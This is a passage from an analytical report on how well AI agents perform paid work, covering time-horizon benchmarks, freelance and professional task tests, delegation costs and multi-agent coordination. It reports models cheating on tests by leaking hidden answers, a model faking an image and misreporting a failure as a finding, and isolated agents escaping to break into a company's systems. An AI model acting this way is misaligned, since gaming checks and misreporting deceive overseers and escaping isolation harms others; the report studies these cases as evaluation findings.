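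Differences between tasks could explain this even if Ord is right about each kind of work. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 20 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Across all the tasks, its horizon would be about 3.2 hours at 50% and 41 minutes at 80%, almost a fivefold gap. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, because it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others of the same length. A failure rate that rises during a task, as it did for the simpler models in the running-total experiment, would make the gap narrower than threefold.

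If differences between tasks explain the gap, a firm that knows which work suits its agents can trust them with longer jobs of that kind than the overall 80% horizon suggests, but it should give them much shorter jobs in the rest of its work.

The next table compares Ord's formula with the type of curve METR uses, set here so that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon. Both start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

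| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If horizons at all success rates double every 3.6 months, going from finishing a 40-hour job half the time to finishing it 99% of the time would take 22 months on Ord's formula, or 28 months on METR's type of curve. If they double every seven months, it would take between 3.5 and 4.5 years. Where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, this alone could delay widespread use until years after the first impressive demonstrations.

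### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

The figure of "about a work week" is rough because the longest horizons rest on very little data. Of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, after METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The longer tasks in the November update help, but as Faisal notes, most of their human times are estimates too.

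Cheating also makes the measurement harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave a horizon of over 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours. The interval for that estimate was very wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to about 16 months of progress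 at the November pace.

Which figure is closest to the model's economic value depends on why it cheated. A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly, so counting all cheating as failure may understate its ability. But an employer who wanted working software has no use for a program that only passes the tests. It can be worse than an open failure, because the employer may not discover the problem until customers do. METR thinks the instructions affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might recover some of the lost value.

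### Work that a computer cannot score

Time horizons outside software can be far shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates programs and websites through the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Horizons in both areas were growing at similar rates, so if they doubled every four months, computer use would be about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving was growing much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

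Some of these differences probably come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, works best when a computer can check those results immediately. A computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have accelerated as much.

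The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), found none of them useful. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgment.

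METR reports that even in software, agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it relies on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still need hours of tidying before a team can use it. According to METR's January note, none of its tasks involves interacting with a person either, so even an agent with a three-year horizon may not be able to replace someone on a three-year project.

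Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon on this internal work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam, an author and investor, calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

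The comparison is rough because Naam did not have METR measurements of the same models and inferred their horizons from their scores on a general index of benchmarks. Some of the tasks employees gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If the gap were real and stayed at 33-fold, agents would reach a given horizon on everyday work about 18 months after METR's trend reaches it. But by Naam's figures the gap has roughly tripled since June, and the delay will grow if the gap keeps growing.

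## Whether agents can do paid work

Everyday work is harder for agents than METR's self-contained tasks, partly because employers rarely spell out the goal or supply all the context. An employee asked to "sort out the supplier contracts" first has to learn which contracts worry the manager, then get the missing ones from a colleague, and may need to know that one supplier is an old friend of the owner. Mistakes can also do more harm at work than on a test, where a wrong answer loses only the marks for that question. A wrong clause in a contract can cost an employer more than the agent saves in a year.

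Even an AI with expert computer skills would leave much paid work undone. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's newest public model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick adds that this standard does not cover most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

Several groups have tried to get closer to the value of AI by building tests out of work that people do for pay.

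### Professional tasks with the context supplied

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. An expert needs about seven hours to complete one.

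For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time, and GPT-5 did so about 39% of the time. OpenAI later reported rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

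A second group of experts found most of GPT-5's losing entries usable. They rated about half as acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and preferred the AI's version in 23% of cases. They considered 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis.

The tasks are still more clearly specified than ordinary work, because each request explains what the client wants and where to find the data. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to look in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The tasks also exclude work that depends on talking to other people or on knowledge nobody has written down.

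### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for a client. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

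Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best of the first agents, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value. Many failures were basic. Of the agents' submissions, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

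Scores then rose from the equivalent of six of the 240 projects to 99 in about a year. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. The latest jump was especially large, as Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

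Some of the progress up to mid-2026 came from giving agents more time, better tools and feedback. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it found no more problems or the budget ran out. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the models alone improved, but an employer can use the same methods and would benefit from the gains whatever their source.

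The projects also leave out work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work. For the same reason, the 41.3% score is not the share of remote jobs that AI can do.

### An employer's own standards

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

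In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A careful researcher would catch some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

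In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model that scores 82% on requirements can finish a much smaller share of jobs, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of requirements, as it does with the number of steps. A model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten in only 14% of attempts.

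However, the average leaves out some automation. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, its average can stay low even as the employer gives AI more work.

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about 39% of GDPval tasks but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Humans graded both, so lenient automated grading cannot explain the difference.

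The kind of work probably explains much of the difference in results. Many GDPval tasks involve documents and spreadsheets, which suit a model that mostly handles text and code. The freelance projects involve much more 3D design, video and audio, where an agent has to operate specialised software and then look at or listen to the result.

How long a job takes a person matters less to whether an agent can do it than time horizons might suggest. On GDPval, models won less often on longer tasks, but on the freelance projects their success rate did not fall when the work took people longer. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled person but is still difficult for AI, while an agent may finish hours' worth of coding in minutes. A firm choosing what to delegate would learn more from trying a few jobs of each kind than from how long they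 take people.

The definition of success also differs. GDPval records which of two pieces of work an expert prefers, the freelance index counts projects a client would accept, and Epoch measures the share of requirements met. Epoch's 65% and GDPval's 83% therefore can't be compared directly, and neither figure measures the share of jobs AI can take over.

### When delegation pays

An employer can profit from an agent that often fails, provided that failures are cheap to detect. Suppose a person would charge H to do a job, the agent costs a, and checking its work costs c. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the job from scratch whenever it fails, the expected cost is

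a + c + (1 − p)H

This is lower than H when

p > (a + c) / H

For a job with H = $800 and a = $20, the agent is worth trying if it succeeds more than 27.5% of the time when checking costs $200, or more than 77.5% of the time when checking costs $600. Making the agent free would lower each threshold by only 2.5 percentage points.

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with costs from GDPval. On average, a professional's work cost $361 per task, reviewing the AI's version cost $86, and running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. The AI therefore has to succeed on more than about 24% of tasks to save money. GPT-4o, which succeeded on 12.5%, would have raised the total cost, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have lowered it by about 15%. The professional cost 474 times as much as GPT-5 alone, but almost all of that saving disappears once someone has to review the work and redo the failures.

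With the same costs and the 83% success rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, the saving would be 59%, and checking would account for more than half of the remaining expense. Even an agent that never failed would save only 76% if somebody still reviewed everything. These figures somewhat understate the saving, because managers often review professionals' work too, and only the extra checking should count against the agent.

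The agent's own cost matters more for freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, attempting an average $633 project saves $100 of human work on average, less than the agent's full budget. At 41.3%, it saves $261, enough to pay for the agent and a fairly cheap check. At the same 41.3% rate, attempting the median project, which costs $200, saves only $83.

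The formula assumes that **checking catches every failure**, and this is often false. Suppose the check misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs $10,000. The thresholds for the $800 job then rise:

| Cost of checking | Success needed if the check catches every failure | Success needed if it misses one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 27.5% | 66% |
| $600 | 77.5% | 90% |

Having another AI check the work is cheaper than having people do it, but may be much less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it to agree with human graders on older models' work. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. A checker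 could notice this only by opening the 3D model in the design software, which is the kind of work that is difficult for agents too.

### How rare failures keep people employed

The formula also assumes that a failed job must be redone from the beginning. Often a person can fix the agent's work instead, which makes a mediocre agent more useful but can keep that person employed long after the agent becomes very accurate.

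A hypothetical firm translates books of 5,000 sentences. A human translator takes 300 hours at $60 an hour, or $18,000 per book. An AI translation costs almost nothing, but comparing it with the original takes 100 hours, or $6,000, and replacing a wrong sentence costs $3.60, the same as having the human translate it from scratch. If the firm skips the check, each wrong sentence in the published book costs it $50 in lost business.

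| Sentences the AI gets right | Person translates | AI translates, person checks | AI translates, nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 95% | $18,000 | $6,900 | $12,500 |
| 99% | $18,000 | $6,180 | $2,500 |
| 99.9% | $18,000 | $6,018 | $250 |

The AI starts to save money once it gets a third of the sentences right. From there to about 97.4% accuracy, the cheapest method is to have a person check everything. Most improvements in this range save little work. Raising accuracy from 90% to 97%, for example, saves only 21 hours per book. At about 97.4%, publishing without a check becomes cheaper, which removes the remaining 108 hours of work all at once.

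If errors cost more, the firm keeps its checkers for longer. At $500 per wrong sentence, which might be realistic for a medical textbook, it keeps them until the AI gets about 99.8% of sentences right.

The number of translators need not fall while people still check the AI's translations. At 95% accuracy, a book needs 115 hours of human work instead of 300, so if lower prices bring in 2.6 times as many books, the firm needs about as many hours as before. Once nobody checks, extra orders create no work for translators. So stable employment in an occupation is weak evidence that AI is far from being able to do the work without people.

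Real firms would probably find cheaper arrangements between these extremes, such as checking only the passages where the AI is likely to be wrong. That would spread the loss of work over a longer period. But selective checking would work only if the firm or the AI could identify those passages.

### Experienced developers with AI

The time spent checking and repairing AI work may explain why AI slowed experienced developers down in one trial, even though software development is the field where AI is strongest. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and, even afterwards, believed it had made them about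 20% faster.

These developers were hard to help because they knew their projects well enough to do the work relatively quickly themselves, so H in the delegation formula was low. The AI lacked that knowledge, and its suggestions often needed correction. The trial is therefore poor evidence about how AI affects beginners or people writing a new program. It is still good evidence that workers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time.

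The result had probably reversed by early 2026. In METR's February update, returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers in 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a 9% slowdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, because the trial probably missed much of the benefit.

Some developers declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do them without AI. If AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks but doesn't speed up the rest, and the developer submits only the rest, the trial will show no effect.

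Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a misleading measure of productivity. Suppose three tasks would each take a developer 90 minutes by hand. With an agent working on each, all three are finished after two hours. A researcher timing each task would record that it took 33% longer with AI, although the developer completed four and a half hours' work in two.

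Everyone in METR's November pilot with two Claude models had AI, so the pilot cannot show how much faster people work with AI than without it. There is still no reliable experimental estimate of how much the agents of late 2026 speed up experienced developers.

### Agents that do not learn on the job

The developers in METR's first trial had years of experience with the same project, an advantage that a more intelligent model would not automatically match. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are valuable employees mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they work. A language model may do a task better than a new employee on the first day, but it will not have improved after six months, because it loses what it learns in a session when the session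 ends.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns to play from reading notes, however good they are. Patel had spent about 100 hours building AI tools for the podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. Patel could not coach them to improve the way one would coach a human editor.

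In the delegation formula, a person's experience lowers the cost of having them do a job, which can make an agent less competitive even if its performance doesn't change. If an employee learns to do the $800 job for $400, an agent whose work costs $200 to check has to succeed 55% of the time to be worth using, instead of 27.5%.

One reply is that a model can learn within its context, the text it can take into account at one time. A long enough context could hold the firm's documents, earlier work and every correction a manager has made. Patel accepts that models improve noticeably during a session. But months of work would not fit in a context of ordinary length, and software that compresses it into a summary has to drop details before anyone knows which ones will matter.

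Memory partly solves this problem. An agent can keep notes in files and look them up when it needs them, as employees do, so the information doesn't have to stay in its context. This works well for facts that are easy to write down, such as which folder holds the contracts, but less well for taste or the sense that a client is becoming unhappy. A mistaken note can also lead the agent to repeat the same error until somebody finds it.

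Developers could instead continue training the model on the firm's own work. Patel objects that this takes deliberate effort for each skill, whereas human editors notice many small things without anyone designing an exercise for them. Much office work is also too hard to score for reinforcement learning. Further training can damage skills the model already had, and a firm would need to repeat some of the training whenever it moved to a better model.

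Patel's critics can also reply that general progress may make much of this learning unnecessary. A newer model could make acceptable charts for Epoch without months of coaching. Developers can also train a common skill once and give it to every customer, while each human employee has to learn it separately. This reply is stronger for knowledge that many firms share than for knowledge that only one firm has.

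As of late 2026, agents commonly have long contexts and written memory, but the evidence suggests that access to the right material is not enough for them to do a job well. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style, it still produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. They found that the models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as coding. A person who had worked at Epoch for a few months would probably have learned the style, even if they couldn't state all its rules.

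Patel's argument is more convincing for permanent staff than for freelancers. A freelancer often starts with a brief from an unfamiliar client and leaves when the project is finished. That leaves little time to learn on the job, so an agent that can't do so is at little disadvantage. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects shows that agents can do a good deal of such work without this ability. It is much weaker evidence that they could do the work of an employee whose value comes from ten years in the same place.

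GDPval and the freelance index test an agent on each job without giving it a chance to learn from earlier work for the same employer. A direct test of Patel's argument would give an agent the same kind of work for the same employer every week for six months, with ordinary feedback. It would measure whether the time a manager spends checking and correcting the agent's work falls as quickly as it does for a new employee.

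## From single agents to whole firms

GDPval and the freelance projects compare an AI's work with one professional's. But most customers buy from firms, which combine people who could not do the whole job alone. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind build an economic model around this difference to try to explain why AI can match people on many tests while the economy barely changes. They argue that AI has to compete with organisations, and that agents are still bad at forming them.

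### Competence and coordination

The model separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at productive tasks such as coding or writing, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it decides how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In the paper's worked example, they combine like this:

output per worker = L × e^(φm / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y* − 1)

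Here L is the firm's competence, m is its number of workers and y* is their average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. Its strength depends on φ, which is 7/4 in the example. The last term is the burden of keeping track of colleagues, which keeps growing as long as y* is below one. Output per worker therefore rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at

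m* = φ / (1 − y*) − 1

With coordination of 0.75, the best size is 1.75 / 0.25 − 1 = 6 workers. Competence does not appear in this formula, so if every worker became twice as skilled, the firm would produce twice as much but its best size would still be six. Better coordination does make larger firms worthwhile:

| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
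| 0.75 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 2.1 |

Once coordination reaches one, a firm has no best size, because each extra worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues doubt that human workers can reach that level, because people forget things, lose information at every handoff and have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI model could in principle share their complete working files and pursue a single objective.

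### An economy of fourteen people

The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the reverse scores. Two coordinators score 1 at both but have a coordination score of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, which gives most weight to the lower one. For a coder alone, it is 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8.

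Six coders in one firm produce 5.0 units each. If three of them swap places with three writers, the firm averages 5 at both skills, its competence is 5, and each worker produces 13.8 units. Pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although nobody's skills have changed. Adding a coordinator to each firm raises the best firm size to seven. Coordinators earn 2.41, compared with 0.70 on their own, even though they would come last in any solo test.

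Now a firm can also run AI, at a cost of 1 per copy. The AI's competence is 1.69 and its coordination 0.78, the averages for the fourteen people tested one at a time. The best firm made up of AI copies has about seven of them, and each produces about 4.9 units, compared with 13.0 for each person in a mixed team. The copies all have the same strengths, so they gain nothing from combining their strengths.

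All fourteen people keep their jobs, but their pay falls. Firms can make as many copies as they like, which pushes the price of output down from 0.30 to about 0.20, the cost of producing it with AI. Specialists' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Both groups still earn far more than the 0.25 they could get outside these firms, so nobody leaves. In a note on the research, Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment in the real economy too.

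The result depends heavily on what "average" means. The average solo score is low because nearly everyone in the example is very bad at one of the two tasks. An AI that matched the average coding score and the average writing score would have 4.43 in each, the same as a seven-person team. Its copies would produce 13.0 units each, and average human pay would fall from 3.90 to about 1, the cost of a copy. Imas and colleagues' definition of minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) covers both meanings of "average".

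The example also exaggerates how much people gain by combining their skills. The researchers tested 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, science and culture. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs, according to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work. That is far less than the near-tripling in the example, although random pairs already combine some different strengths.

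### Four regimes, and two ways to lose a job

Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI in two markets. Any quantity sells at a fixed price in the large market, while buyers in the niche market want no more than 200 units.

| Regime | AI's abilities | Firms | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but behind the best people at some task; coordination below one | AI firms of about seven copies, alongside human firms | All employed, at lower pay |
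| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone at both tasks; coordination no higher than one | AI firms still have about seven copies | All employed; coordinators earn 0.48 and specialists 0.39 |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above one, but behind the best people at some task | One giant AI firm supplies the large market | Specialists keep work in the niche market; some coordinators lose theirs |
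| Superintelligence | Better than everyone at everything; coordination above one | One giant AI firm supplies the large market | Specialists keep work in the niche market; coordinators lose theirs |

Imas and colleagues claim that specialists can keep their jobs even under superintelligence because they accept pay low enough to compete with the cost of computing. The claim covers only AI that has just crossed the threshold of superintelligence. They also expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity to prevent a single giant firm from forming in practice.

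People can lose their jobs gradually or all at once, depending on whether they work alongside AI. To show this, the paper raises what people could earn elsewhere to 1, which is also the cost of an AI copy. In a firm that mixes people and AI, each improvement in the AI's skills makes it worth replacing a few more people. As the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, the number of specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero.

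If people work in separate, human-only firms, better AI may eliminate no jobs until AI firms become cheaper than human ones. With AI task skills fixed at 4, that happens when coordination reaches about 0.85. Specialist employment then drops from twelve to zero, because each AI copy produces about 13.7 units, roughly as much as a person in a mixed team of coders and writers, at the same cost.

"Sudden" here means that a small change in ability has a large effect. The model has no time dimension. It compares economies in which firms have already finished adjusting, so the same drop could take a month or twenty years.

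### Larger firms without much more output

*The Economics of Intelligence*, a companion essay by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), presents coordination thresholds as a trigger of true economic transformation. But in their example, coordination has more effect on who produces than on how much is produced. Raising the AI's competence from 1.69 to 9 makes each copy 5.3 times as productive with no improvement in coordination. Raising coordination from 0.78 to just below one only doubles output per copy, however large the firm.

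Crossing the threshold raises output per copy only slightly at first. In a firm of a million copies, each copy produces 15% more at a coordination of 1.01 than at exactly one, and four times as much at 1.1. AI that had barely crossed the threshold could therefore put every rival in a large market out of business while national output hardly changed. Goods could also become far cheaper without AI ever crossing the threshold, if it were very good at the tasks.

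Imas and colleagues chose the formulas behind these numbers for convenience, and they call the output formula a little "ad hoc". Their general results need weaker assumptions but give only the direction of change, not its size. Nobody has measured φ for real firms, or where AI stands on the coordination scale.

### How well groups of agents work together

The closest thing to a measurement is how fast output grows with the number of agents. If output is proportional to the number of agents raised to some power, that power corresponds to coordination in large firms, and it must be above one for AI to be supercooperative. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord of 0.48 to 0.68. At those powers, doubling a team raises its output by 39 to 60%. With these estimates, the best-size formula gives teams of only two to four agents, smaller than the human ones.

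Other evidence they cite is just as discouraging. Cemri and colleagues found that groups of language models failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, often because agents lost information at handoffs or did not check results properly. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credits coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. He says agents easily settle into working separately during training.

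Extra agents add so little partly because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number has a fixed limit, and further agents only repeat what the others have found. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that teams of identical models could even perform worse as they grew, mainly because of coordination overhead.

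Newer models have not removed the problem. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a software-building benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of four comparisons. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) discusses five classic failures of human groups, including free riding and overuse of shared resources, and reports that four have appeared in the company's own agent teams.

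An incident from July 2026 is harder to interpret. During security tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents acted on false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. But the agents also pursued a joint plan that nobody gave them, which suggests that they can organise themselves rather well.

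The best evidence that coordination can improve comes from training models for it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a small company, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists and all share one reward. On a benchmark of professional work, its score rose from 21.4% with one agent to 37.0% with eight specialists. Two other models without this training did worse as a company than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. During training, the agents also began to appoint lead engineers and review each other's work more often.

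Most of that improvement came from the extra computing. When a single agent had to write as much text as the whole company, it achieved about four fifths of the gain. On coding benchmarks, the eight-specialist company did no better than one agent, and on one of them its score fell from 48.3% to 41.6%. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as one. However, lines of code are a poor measure of output, and leaving the chief executive out of the count makes growth look slower than it was.

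The company's clearest advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the single agent's time. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that Ord's estimates leave out this benefit, which could be worth a lot to a customer who needs a result today.

Better ways of sharing information may also help. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), from Meta, replaces direct messages and central managers with a shared workspace, and reports gains up to 128 agents while using less computation than rival designs. Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid for the chance to act and gradually specialise. OpenAI has used far more agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, about 10,000 worked at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

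None of these results shows coordination above one. A team of 128 can beat a team of 64 and still fall far short of doubling its output, and a benchmark score capped at 100% cannot show increasing returns. The results do suggest that today's weak coordination may be partly due to a lack of training, in which case it could improve quickly.

Even agents that coordinated perfectly might have to wait for people. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI as reducing the time a manager spends on each worker, but only down to a floor. The floor is the time a manager still needs for decisions such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If each worker takes 10% of a manager's time, the manager can lead ten people. If AI cuts that to a floor of 2%, the manager can lead at most 50, however good the AI becomes. Farach assumes the floor and does not measure it. An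 agent that can cheaply build and test all three proposed versions of a product could lower it, because the manager would have less to judge in advance.

### Work as a chain of steps

A firm can benefit from AI long before agents run the firm, but it may have to change how it divides work into jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the analysis, someone has to check the analysis, but if AI finds the data, analyses them and drafts the report in one run, someone has to check only the report. Because the whole chain needs only one check, having AI do another step in it can add almost no work for people.

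Suppose each of the three middle steps takes an hour by hand, or 180 minutes in all. For each AI attempt, whether at one step or all three, a person spends 30 minutes instructing the AI and checking its work, and repeats this until the attempt succeeds. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability q, the person spends an average of 3 × 30/q minutes when checking every step, and 30/q³ minutes when checking only the report.

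| Success at each step | Check every step | Check only the report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 60% | 150 minutes | 139 minutes |
| 80% | 113 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 35 minutes |

At 50%, AI saves no time. At 95%, it cuts the time by nearly half if the firm checks every step, and by four fifths if the firm checks only the report.

One weak step can prevent most of this gain. If the AI succeeds 95% of the time at finding data and drafting but only 10% of the time at analysis, a person should do the analysis by hand, and the three steps take 123 minutes. Raising the success rate on analysis to 25% saves nothing, because doing it by hand is still quicker. Raising it to 95% cuts the total to 35 minutes. A firm could therefore see no benefit from several better models in a row and then a large benefit from the next.

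Chains save much less when a mistake in the data would not show in the finished report, because people still have to check the intermediate steps.

Demirer and colleagues find some support for the idea in records of how people use Anthropic's models. The steps AI does in a job tend to be next to each other, and people are more likely to give it a particular step in occupations where it also does the steps just before and after. AI does a smaller share of the steps that suit it when they are scattered through the job. For example, preparing a lecture includes a long block of research and drafting that AI could take over, while a tutor keeps switching between explaining and listening. This evidence is indirect, because a language model put each occupation's steps in order, and jobs with neighbouring AI steps may differ in other ways.

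### Why redesign takes time

In many firms, a database specialist, an analyst and a writer would each handle one of the three steps. If their jobs stay the same, each checks their own part, and the firm stays in the table's middle column. To reach the last column, the firm has to make one person responsible for the whole chain, train that person to judge the result and find other work for the other two. Demirer and colleagues treat jobs, skills and wages as fixed in the short run and flexible in the long run, but do not estimate how long the transition takes. Factories faced a similar problem when they switched to electric power.

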